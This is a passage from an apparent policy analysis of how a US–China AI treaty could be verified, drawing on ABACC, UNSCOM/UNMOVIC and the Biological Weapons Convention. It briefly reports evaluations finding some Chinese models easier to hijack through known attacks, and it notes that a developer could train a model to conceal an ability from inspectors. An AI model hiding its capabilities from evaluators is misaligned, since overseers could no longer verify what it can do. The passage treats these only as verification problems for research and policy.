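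A new method can take a long time to earn that trust. ABACC developed a way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, by capturing it on alumina pellets. The IAEA and laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Belgium and France tested the method, and an American standards organisation certified it. Inspectors first used it routinely in 2024, well over a decade after ABACC first published it abroad.

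### Whether the model would suit Washington and Beijing

The best argument for copying ABACC is that each government would have to accept the same inspections it demands of the other. If the United States asked to interview Chinese engineers in private, China could do the same with American engineers. Neither side would lightly demand access for show, and neither could dismiss the inspections as something strong countries impose on weak ones. But two governments with valuable secrets may both prefer weak inspections.

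A bilateral agreement would need only two ratifications, although the United States would have to pass a law to let Chinese inspectors into private data centres. The agency could start with experts the governments already employ. ABACC has a full-time staff of 23, so the permanent organisation probably would not need to be large.

The borrowed inspectors would be harder to find. ABACC takes them from the nuclear industry, and the 55 people it called in during 2024 spent about ten days each on inspections. Doing the same for AI would mean sending engineers from OpenAI into the data centres of DeepSeek, its Chinese competitor. The inspectors would have to come from government offices and universities instead, and there might not be enough of them. Suppose that each country declared 100 data centres and that a monthly visit to each took ten inspector-days. The total would be

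200 × 12 × 10 = 24,000 inspector-days a year,

or 44 times ABACC's effort in 2024. At ten days each, the agency would need 2,400 part-time inspectors. With people who inspected for 200 days a year, it would need 120, but that would be a permanent inspectorate rather than a pool of borrowed experts.

Brazil and Argentina also had an easier promise to keep than the United States and China would. Neither had built a bomb, so both could agree to have none. The United States and China already have powerful models, and would be agreeing to stay below a limit while continuing to compete. A small violation could give one of them a real advantage and would look much like permitted work.

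Domestic politics also helped in Brazil and Argentina. Both countries had recently left military rule, and their elected presidents had their own reasons to bring secret nuclear programmes under civilian control. Opening the plants to the neighbouring country strengthened the presidents at home. Neither Trump nor Xi has a comparable reason to open his country's AI projects to a rival.

Brazil's and Argentina's nuclear programmes were state-owned and roughly similar in size. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, and the leading American developers are private companies. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent said in May he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead. A government that negotiates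 because it is ahead may lose interest if the agreement threatens its lead, and China may suspect that any limit is meant to preserve that lead. South America's experience shows that inspections need not be equal in number to be fair, but both governments would have to accept the limit itself.

Brazil and Argentina had the IAEA to check their conclusions, but no such organisation exists for AI. Other countries would have to trust the United States and China to report each other's violations, even when both had an interest in keeping quiet.

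These differences count more heavily against a full bilateral inspectorate than against the smaller steps that came before ABACC. Some of those steps have plausible equivalents:

| Brazil and Argentina | Possible US–Chinese equivalent |
|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement, 1980 | The AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 |
| Private notice before announcing enrichment, 1983 and 1987 | Advance notice of the largest training runs |
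| Presidents' visits to secret plants, 1987–1988 | Visits by specialists to a testing laboratory and a data centre |
| Common accounting system, 1990 | Exchange of chip lists in a shared format |
| Bilateral treaty and agency, 1991 | Mutual inspections at a few declared sites |
| Agreement with the IAEA in force, 1994 | Outside testers who reach their own conclusions |

Brazil and Argentina created a joint agency eleven years after their first agreement. The United States and China could move faster, but so far they have reached only a first agreement.

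In the meantime, the institutes could prepare for verification. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", a modest approach that would let each country improve its own safeguards without first agreeing on a common institution.

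If the United States and China later wanted outside confirmation, testers from other countries could provide it, as the IAEA does for Brazil and Argentina. The Network could not do this as a body because it includes the United States but not China. Individual institutes could if both governments accepted them, and they might work alongside qualified laboratories from WAICO's member states.

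## National security agencies as neutral inspectors: the UN Special Commission in Iraq

Outside testers could confirm what the United States and China report about each other only if both governments believed the testers worked for everyone. Yet the most experienced government testers work for offices that serve their own state's security. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which worked to disarm Iraq from 1991 to 1999, had the same problem because it borrowed its experts from governments. It destroyed much of Iraq's arsenal but lost its standing when it emerged that American intelligence had used it as cover.

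### Borrowed experts in Iraq

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 as part of the Gulf War ceasefire terms. UNSCOM had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The Council's resolutions bound Iraq and gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, which is broader access than any arms control treaty provides.

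The United Nations had no staff for this work, so governments supplied them. Ewen Buchanan joined in 1995, after UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find a replacement for an official. He recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that most of his colleagues had also come from supporting governments. Governments usually kept paying the people they lent. As the Mail & Guardian noted, this left the inspectors open to the charge that their first loyalty was to their own countries.

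UNSCOM nevertheless destroyed 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and it demolished Iraq's main biological weapons factory. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) credits UNSCOM with dismantling most of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and its ballistic missiles.

The inspectors needed help from intelligence agencies because Iraq's declarations were far from complete. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iraq claimed to have no nuclear weapons capacity, but national agencies gave the IAEA the evidence that led it to the secret programme. The United States also lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane.

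UNSCOM then began to gather intelligence itself. Iraq was moving documents and equipment out of the inspectors' way, so UNSCOM listened to the radio traffic of the units hiding them. The same security forces protected Saddam Hussein, so an intercepted message about a hidden missile part might also help Washington locate him. A Washington Post article of January 1999, circulated by Klevnas, reported that the United States had monitored these forces' coded communications on and off for nearly three years, using equipment that the inspectors had secretly installed. TIME reported that a US Defense Intelligence Agency operative entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team in March 1998. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described an operation to penetrate Iraq's intelligence apparatus and track Saddam's movements.

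Accounts differ on how much UNSCOM knew. Some of the eavesdropping arguably fell within its mandate and benefited Washington as a by-product. But American services had placed agents in the teams without UNSCOM's knowledge, according to a later Washington Post report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. US officials denied to TIME that they had misused UNSCOM, and a White House aide said that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

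The aide had a point, since inspecting an unwilling state means uncovering its secrets. Inspection differs from espionage in who receives the information and what they do with it. Vest and Madsen (1999) argued that Washington wanted the information for future air strikes, and that France and Russia, which hoped to do business with Iraq, had also used inspectors as spies.

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors had left just before, and UNSCOM never returned. Vest and Madsen blame the spying revelations for UNSCOM's end, while the Washington Institute blames the bombing. The order of events suggests that both mattered, since the bombing ended the inspectors' access and the revelations a few weeks later made it much harder to regain. Diplomats quoted in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook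 for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) doubted that the inspection system would survive, and some feared for the UN's other disarmament work.

### What UNMOVIC changed

A UN panel reviewed the system in early 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the panel advised UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan, and to monitor Iraq only for the purposes of the Security Council's resolutions. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

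UNMOVIC's staff worked under UN contracts for UN pay. A share of Iraq's oil revenue funded the organisation, so it did not depend on contributions from interested governments. Blix also recruited more widely. The Mail & Guardian reported that his team of 270 came from 44 countries, about three times as many countries as before, and that only a quarter of the staff came from UNSCOM. The 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons made up about a third of the team.

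Blix still wanted intelligence agencies to tell UNMOVIC where to look, but his principle was that UNMOVIC would not collect intelligence for them in return. In the Arms Control Association's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he described how one tip led inspectors to a stash of documents. The find might have meant that Iraq was hiding its records in private homes, or only that a scientist had taken work home, and the inspectors never found a second stash.

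These rules reduced the danger of spying but did not remove it. Blix said he could not rule out spies on his team and would order any intelligence agents off it. In 2004 he said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office, which staff contracts could not have prevented.

Independence from national governments also meant that UNMOVIC began with few people from UNSCOM, and therefore with less experience of how Iraq hid things. The Washington Institute argued that the new structure made the body less independent by giving the Security Council much more control over its chairman. It said some Council members who wanted to placate Iraq pressed Blix not to assign knowledgeable inspectors. States can thus use a demand for neutral staff to get weak inspectors, much as Iran used its right to refuse named inspectors.

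UNMOVIC inspected about 400 sites between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and their searchers also found none. The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007. The Herald reported that proposals to preserve its expertise or create a standing inspection agency for use in any country failed.

### What the British and American institutes are for

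Britain's AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. The institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the defence laboratory that runs Porton Down. In its job advertisements that year, the institute required basic vetting for every recruit, strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and mentioned higher clearance for some posts.

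CAISI's mission is more openly national. The Commerce Department's founding statement of June 2025 made it the technology industry's main point of contact in the government. It also told CAISI to:

- test American and "adversary" AI systems for capabilities that threaten national security
- look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies
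- represent American interests abroad, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international AI standards

An inspector could do the first of these jobs for a treaty body but could not do the last and remain neutral, because the treaty would itself be international regulation of American technology.

By October 2026 the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes an informal arrangement that critics fear might lead the government to alter or mute findings to please technology companies. Supporters think it could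 bring the institute more influence and money. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has had no permanent head since a director was fired within days of his appointment in April and his successor resigned a few months later.

The House science committee advanced a bill in June to establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for one administration to abolish or redirect the institute, but its staff would still serve the United States.

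### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show how a national security office handles a rival's technology. The newest come first.

| Model and developer | Date | Tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026, with AISI | 41 software flaws to exploit; one simulated company network | Well below leading US models |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Similar to a US model from December 2025 |
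| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five areas | About eight months behind the frontier |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Late 2025 | Capabilities, censorship and adoption | Behind on cyber and software tasks; heavily censored in Chinese |
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four US models for comparison | Behind on nearly all; easier to hijack |

The newest evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was also the fastest, appearing a week after the model's release. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target. The leading American models reached that stage in 20 of 41 cases on average.

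The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%, and six successes with a rate from 26% to 88%. The average number of steps is therefore better evidence of a gap than the count of completed attacks. The testers pointed out that the network had no active defenders.

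Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models, which averaged 76.2% on the software flaws, were not named. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to check the headline comparison would therefore not know which models to test, and the choice would affect the result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated two weeks earlier, gives scores on the same benchmark for three named models: 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 scored 32%, which is fairly close to the first two but less than half the unnamed models' average. The two sets of results are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other.

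The GLM-5.2 report is the most detailed and in several ways the fairest. CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. For mathematics problems, it used the developer's instructions, without which the model scored 5–10% lower. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on the model.

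To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)).

On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger will solve it about 91% of the time. Digital Today (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, a lead that multiplies the odds by about 3.2. CAISI can also use the scale to express a gap in months, by finding when an American model first reached the same score.

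The result depends on which tasks are used. On a public software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored about 6 points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, it scored 36 points below. CAISI prefers private tests because developers cannot have trained on them, and this may explain the difference. A Chinese critic could answer that the private test happens to suit American models, but could not check this without access to the test.

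The older evaluations included political tests. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, according to NIST. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. These findings are legitimate for a government deciding which software to buy, but they have no bearing on a treaty about dangerous capabilities, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept an inspector who also assessed its politics. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the purpose clear when he presented the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" (NIST).

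Others criticised CAISI for publishing too little. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its model evaluations. CAISI still issues guidance, such as the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An office that can choose which results to release can give a misleading overall picture even if every report it publishes is accurate.

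The former official would like allies to test Chinese models together and pointed to the Network as a place where they already share methods. That would be a reasonable use of the Network, but it would give China another reason to reject the Network as an inspectorate. Some American politicians want to go further. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared their spread to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

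China has tended to treat such warnings as political. When several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, its foreign ministry accused them of overstretching the idea of national security. China also has its own testers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the research academy CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its assessments. But China and the United States cannot test each other's models equally. CAISI can download many of the best Chinese models, and American companies also give it versions of their models with some safeguards switched off. Chinese testers can usually use the leading American models only as ordinary users, if at all.

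### The argument against neutrality

The case against using the institutes as inspectors has four premises:

1. Their mission is to serve one country.
2. A government hires, pays and can dismiss their staff.
3. Inspectors would see secrets that their own intelligence services and companies want.
4. Some of their countries have leading AI companies to protect.

A rival could conclude from these premises that the institutes' findings will be biased and that the institutes will misuse their access. The history of UNSCOM gives more support to the second conclusion. The spying scandal showed that governments had used the inspections for their own purposes, but not that inspectors had measured anything wrongly.

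Testing skills are less confined to the national institutes than they were. METR and other private evaluators now work inside the leading companies, and private firms also write tests for the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American institute. The government chose the subject, and Scale built the benchmark and tried it on about 30 models. An international body could commission tests in the same way. Defenders of the institutes can argue more convincingly that outsiders lack the skills for the secret part of the work. To judge whether an answer would really help someone make a nerve agent, a tester may need knowledge that governments keep inside defence laboratories.

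International bodies often borrow national experts. ABACC uses inspectors from the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear industries, and the OPCW relies on military laboratories, including Porton Down. UNSCOM also borrowed its experts, so the practice is not safe in itself. The risk depends on what information the experts can collect for their own governments. A chemist at Porton Down receives a coded vial, and a Brazilian who inspects an Argentine plant knows that Argentines will inspect Brazil's. UNSCOM's teams took listening equipment into Iraq, and Iraq got nothing comparable in return.

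The remaining reply is that rules can separate an expert's two roles. Such rules would answer some of the premises much better than others.

#### Mission and employer

An international contract can change the duties of a tester on loan, but not those of the institute that lends the tester. CAISI could lend a tester who took orders only from the treaty body, while CAISI itself went on promoting American standards. This conflict of interest would be most serious if the institute also wrote the treaty's test methods. A method can favour one side by not testing for things that side's models do. Blind testing by several laboratories would not expose this bias, because it shows only whether laboratories apply the method correctly. A committee that included the rival governments would therefore have to approve the methods.

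UNMOVIC's rules on contracts and pay are a good answer to the concern that inspectors employed by their governments won't be neutral. The treaty body could appoint testers for a fixed term that their governments could not cut short, and pay them from compulsory contributions or a small fee on advanced chips. These rules would protect testers less after the term ended, because a tester who had reported a violation by their home government might have no job to return to. A ban on going straight back to a government institute or a developer would reduce the pressure to overlook violations, but it would also deter applicants in a field where companies already pay far more.

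#### Secrets

Employment rules do the least to protect secrets, because a UN employee can still be a spy. Physical limits would work better, such as a jointly guarded computing centre and checks on every instrument the inspectors bring. UNSCOM could not have relied on such limits, because it was looking for things that Iraq denied having. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem whenever it searched for a hidden computing cluster.

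The inspectorate would then need intelligence from national agencies, and even if it sent none back, its actions could reveal information to them. Suppose an American agency reports that a warehouse in China contains undeclared chips. If inspectors go there a week later, the agency learns that they found the tip credible, and the treaty council's next report may show whether the tip was right. Visiting some randomly chosen sites at the same time would hide from China which visit followed a tip, but not from the agency that sent it. The agency might also have invented the tip to get inspectors into a building it was curious about. The inspectorate would need its own analysts to assess tips, and should look for a second source before acting on one.

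#### Home companies

An American inspector might go easy on OpenAI, or learn something useful to OpenAI while inspecting DeepSeek. A rule that barred inspectors from their own country's companies and those companies' competitors would leave American and Chinese inspectors with almost no leading developers to inspect. The body could instead send teams with an American member, a Chinese member and a leader from a third country. Inspectors could also declare their shareholdings and past employers, and accept a ban on trading in AI companies' shares.

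These measures deal with an individual's interests, but they do not stop a government from favouring its own industry when it decides what to disclose. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement to settle a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A treaty would have to give the international body, not the home government, the right to decide when its inspectors' results go to the other parties.

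| Premise | Safeguards that help | What they leave unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| National mission | International orders for each inspector; rivals approve the methods | The institute still serves its own state |
| National employer | International contracts and pay; fixed terms | Reprisals after the inspector goes home |
| Access to secrets | Checked instruments; data stay on site; no intelligence in return | Searches for hidden sites; what a tipster can infer |
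| Home companies | Mixed teams; declared interests; results belong to the treaty body | A government that withholds its own evidence |

The safeguards work best when the inspected state can control what testers take away, as in a guarded computing centre that holds models under code names. Institute staff on loan could test models under those conditions. They would be a poor choice for deciding which undeclared sites to search or assessing secret tips, because no one outside the team could check what information they passed on. The treaty body would need its own permanent staff for those tasks.

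## The Biological Weapons Convention: voluntary cooperation without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Iraq's biological weapons programme, which UNSCOM had to dismantle, drew attention to the lack of an inspectorate in 1991. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, as Russia's President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

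Governments have tried to make up for the BWC's lack of inspectors with declarations, expert studies and talks. The seismologists' voluntary work became the core of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system, but nearly forty years of voluntary cooperation on biological weapons have not led to verification. This makes the BWC the obvious cautionary example for the Network. The comparison is not exact, because the Network, unlike the BWC, has testers but no binding ban.

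### Declarations since 1987

In 1986 the parties agreed to send one another yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. These confidence-building measures were meant to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The first round took place in 1987, and the parties revised the forms in 1991 and 2011, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). The 1991 revision added defence research and vaccine plants.

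Participation was poor at first. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported that 58 states had sent at least one declaration by 1993, but only 12 had taken part in all seven rounds. The number of states taking part each year first passed 100 in 2023, when it reached 106. It rose to 113 in 2024, about 60% of the parties, and stood at 101 by mid-August 2025. The later figures come from *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), one of Richard Guthrie's reports on the treaty's meetings.

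More declarations have not brought the parties much closer to verification. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, describes doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and notes that they get too little analysis and that access to many of them is restricted. Guthrie adds that the declarations are not detailed enough to judge compliance. Longer forms might discourage states from submitting them, but simpler ones would reveal less. Preparing the declarations does have some domestic value, because ministries have to find out what laboratories their country has.

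Some parties consider voluntary openness a distraction from formal verification, while others see it as a way to test ideas for verification. Either argument could apply to the Network.

### The experts' study and the failed protocol

In 1991 the parties set up a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Like the seismologists, the experts had no mandate to negotiate. They had to consider how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

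The first list in the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) has 21 verification measures. Twelve were off-site, such as declarations, satellite images and monitoring of scientific publications, and nine were on-site, including interviews, sampling and audits. The experts agreed that no single measure could show whether a state was making weapons, but some combinations could provide useful information. They also discussed two trial inspections, one by Canada and the Netherlands at a large vaccine plant and one by the United Kingdom at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets.

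VEREX met for only eight weeks over 18 months. It could say that the measures would be useful "to varying degrees", but it had no worldwide trials like the seismologists' to show how often those measures would catch a violator.

The parties then began negotiating a legally binding protocol. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, write that negotiators met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Their draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who had also chaired VEREX, wrote a shorter compromise text. Under it, states would declare certain facilities, and an international body would visit some of them and investigate suspected violations.

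Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that in July 2001 over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported the compromise as the basis for a decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no changes would make it work, and the talks collapsed.

Tóth's text might have failed even with American support. Revill and colleagues say that other major powers shared some American concerns, and that most Western governments had already replaced the word "verification" with softer phrases about confidence. In May, China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states had asked to return to the earlier draft.

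### The working group of 2022

Verification returned to the parties' agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027 and decides by consensus, so any party can block the result. Any party can also block decisions at the parties' yearly meeting. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure in December 2025. They closed the three-day meeting on its first day.

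By the end of the working group's August 2026 session, delegations had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Final agreement is further away than this figure suggests, because no state's agreement to any part is binding until all states accept the whole. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about whether verification arrangements might be legally binding.

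Even if states agreed to the whole draft, it would not create an inspectorate. It provides for a body to give scientific advice, another to promote international cooperation, and a group to discuss verification. A UN transcript records a proposal that this group consider prohibited activities, biological agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. VEREX, an earlier group of verification experts, had much the same subjects in 1992.

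The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### Why the protocol failed, and how far AI is similar

#### Dual-use equipment

*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) begins the American case by contrasting biology with chemistry. A limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment, so failure to declare one is itself suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Under the protocol, states would declare an almost random selection of these, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection.

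Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them at random and receives 50 visits a year. The chance that inspectors visit a particular site in a given year is

(500 ÷ 10,000) × (50 ÷ 500) = 0.5%.

A government with something to hide could reduce the chance further by leaving the site off its list.

AI chips also have many lawful uses, but a large training run currently needs thousands of them in one place or closely linked. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which does not fit bacteria. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore closer to the chemical case for now. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, about 120 chips could do in four years what 10,000 do today, and inspectors would face something more like Mahley's problem. Under a rule about capabilities, they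 would face it immediately, because even a small model could break the rule.

The BWC's central rule is also hard to check because it depends on purpose. It bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful uses, so the same pathogen culture may be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. A ban on "unsafe" AI would have the same problem, but a numerical limit on training compute would avoid it.

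#### Commercial and military secrets

A drug plant's capacity can reveal its market size and likely profit, and its equipment layout can reveal why it is efficient. Mahley argued that safeguards could not reliably keep inspectors from inferring this information, and that a company that used them might look guilty. The trial inspections had produced more reassuring results eight years earlier, but these did not persuade the American pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries. Successful AI trials between friendly governments might likewise do little to reassure companies that fear theft.

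An AI company has more to lose from a leak than a vaccine maker does, but inspectors could test its model in a guarded computing centre and take away only the result, which they could not do at a vaccine plant. Testing models this way may be essential to any agreement that includes China. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes.

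The AI industry is also more willing than the biotechnology industry to accept outside scrutiny. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector in Iraq, who said that the biotechnology industry never accepted intrusive inspections. Several leading AI companies have let in outside evaluators, although on terms the companies helped to set. They might object more strongly to inspectors they could not choose.

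The United States also wanted to protect its defence research, which can use some of the same agents as a weapons programme. An AI treaty would have a similar problem with military projects and with safety testing, which can involve removing a model's safeguards.

#### Low confidence of detection

Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information about biological weapons. Supporters of the protocol aimed only to make a government considering cheating unsure whether it could hide. Checks can deter cheating even if they might miss it. If the chance of detection were 20% each year, independent of other years, a five-year violation would have a 67% chance of being detected.

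Whether inspectors could detect a violation of an AI treaty depends on the rule being broken. They have a reasonable chance of noticing a very large undeclared cluster, but a much poorer chance of finding an ability that a developer has trained a model to conceal. A treaty that relied mainly on capability evaluations would therefore face the objection Mahley made in 2001.

#### Access to technology

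The negotiators also argued about trade. Some states wanted exporters to give up their joint controls on biological equipment and materials once the protocol took effect, and the United States refused. The dispute has continued since the protocol negotiations. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, lists transfer controls among the most contested issues of the August session.

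Countries with few AI chips may likewise ask what they would get for admitting inspectors. Belfield's chip agreement would offer them advanced chips, and China might care about that offer as much as about how inspections would work.

### The case that the Network helps

Research on international relations gives some reason to expect voluntary technical work to lead to further cooperation. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and of what counts as evidence. Governments that are unsure what to do turn to these specialists for advice. If specialists in several countries give the same advice, their governments may come to want compatible policies.

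Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that states can agree on soft law, meaning commitments with little or no legal force, more easily than on treaties, and can use it to learn what works before they bind themselves. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, for example, governments adopted two treaties within five months, one on early warning and one on emergency assistance. They could draw on nonbinding guidelines that the IAEA had already issued.

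Wilkinson and colleagues apply a similar argument to the institutes. They expect that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis, when governments will have little time. In three earlier crises they studied, governments did best when they could use existing institutions and expertise. They recommend that governments prepare the institutes in advance to act as public authorities with funding and formal duties in a crisis. They also say that voluntary exchanges between AI experts have already helped build consensus despite national differences.

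Belfield also sees the institutes' shared methods as a foundation for binding rules, and Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that the institutes would oversee.

VEREX shows the limits of this argument. Its experts agreed only on a weak conclusion, which left governments without an answer when Mahley said inspections would not work. The Network could give them a better answer if it measured its success rate. Suppose one institute hid ten false entries in a set of training records and others found eight. Negotiators would then have a detection rate to debate and a list of the two entries the testers missed.

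### The case that the Network hinders

Voluntary cooperation can also make a treaty less attractive. Let T be the value to a government of a treaty with inspections, V the value of voluntary cooperation without one, and C the cost of accepting the inspections. The government will prefer the treaty if

T − V > C.

The Network can lower the burden of joining a treaty (C) by developing reliable methods and training people. It also raises the value of voluntary cooperation (V), because governments already get some of the information and reassurance that a treaty would provide. A government joins only if the value of the treaty (T) exceeds V by more than C. Suppose T is 100, V is 40 and C is 70. The government would gain 60 from the treaty, which is less than C, so it stays out. If the Network lowers C to 50 and raises V only to 45, the gain is 55 and the government joins. If V rises to 55 instead,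 the gain is only 45, and the government stays in the Network without joining the treaty.

V includes political credit. A minister who can point to an institute and its international partners may face less pressure to negotiate anything stronger, even if the partners cannot check any promises. The signatories of the Paris Declaration gave the Network a role in making evaluations comparable but none in judging compliance. This is consistent with the concern but does not prove it, since some of these governments might have avoided a treaty anyway.

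The history of the BWC does not prove that voluntary cooperation does harm either, and is better evidence that it is insufficient. The parties had already been exchanging declarations for years when they began to negotiate the protocol, and Mahley's case against the protocol rested on its own faults, not on the merits of the declarations.

Dependence on companies is a more immediate problem. Wilkinson and colleagues say that regulators largely lack the computing resources to evaluate frontier models independently and rely on developers' reports or voluntary access. The British parliamentary committee that reported on AI safety in November 2026 also objected to this dependence. An institute that wants to test a company's next model has a reason to be careful about what it publishes on the current one. The longer testing remains voluntary, the more easily companies can present a legal duty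 to allow it as a breach of trust.

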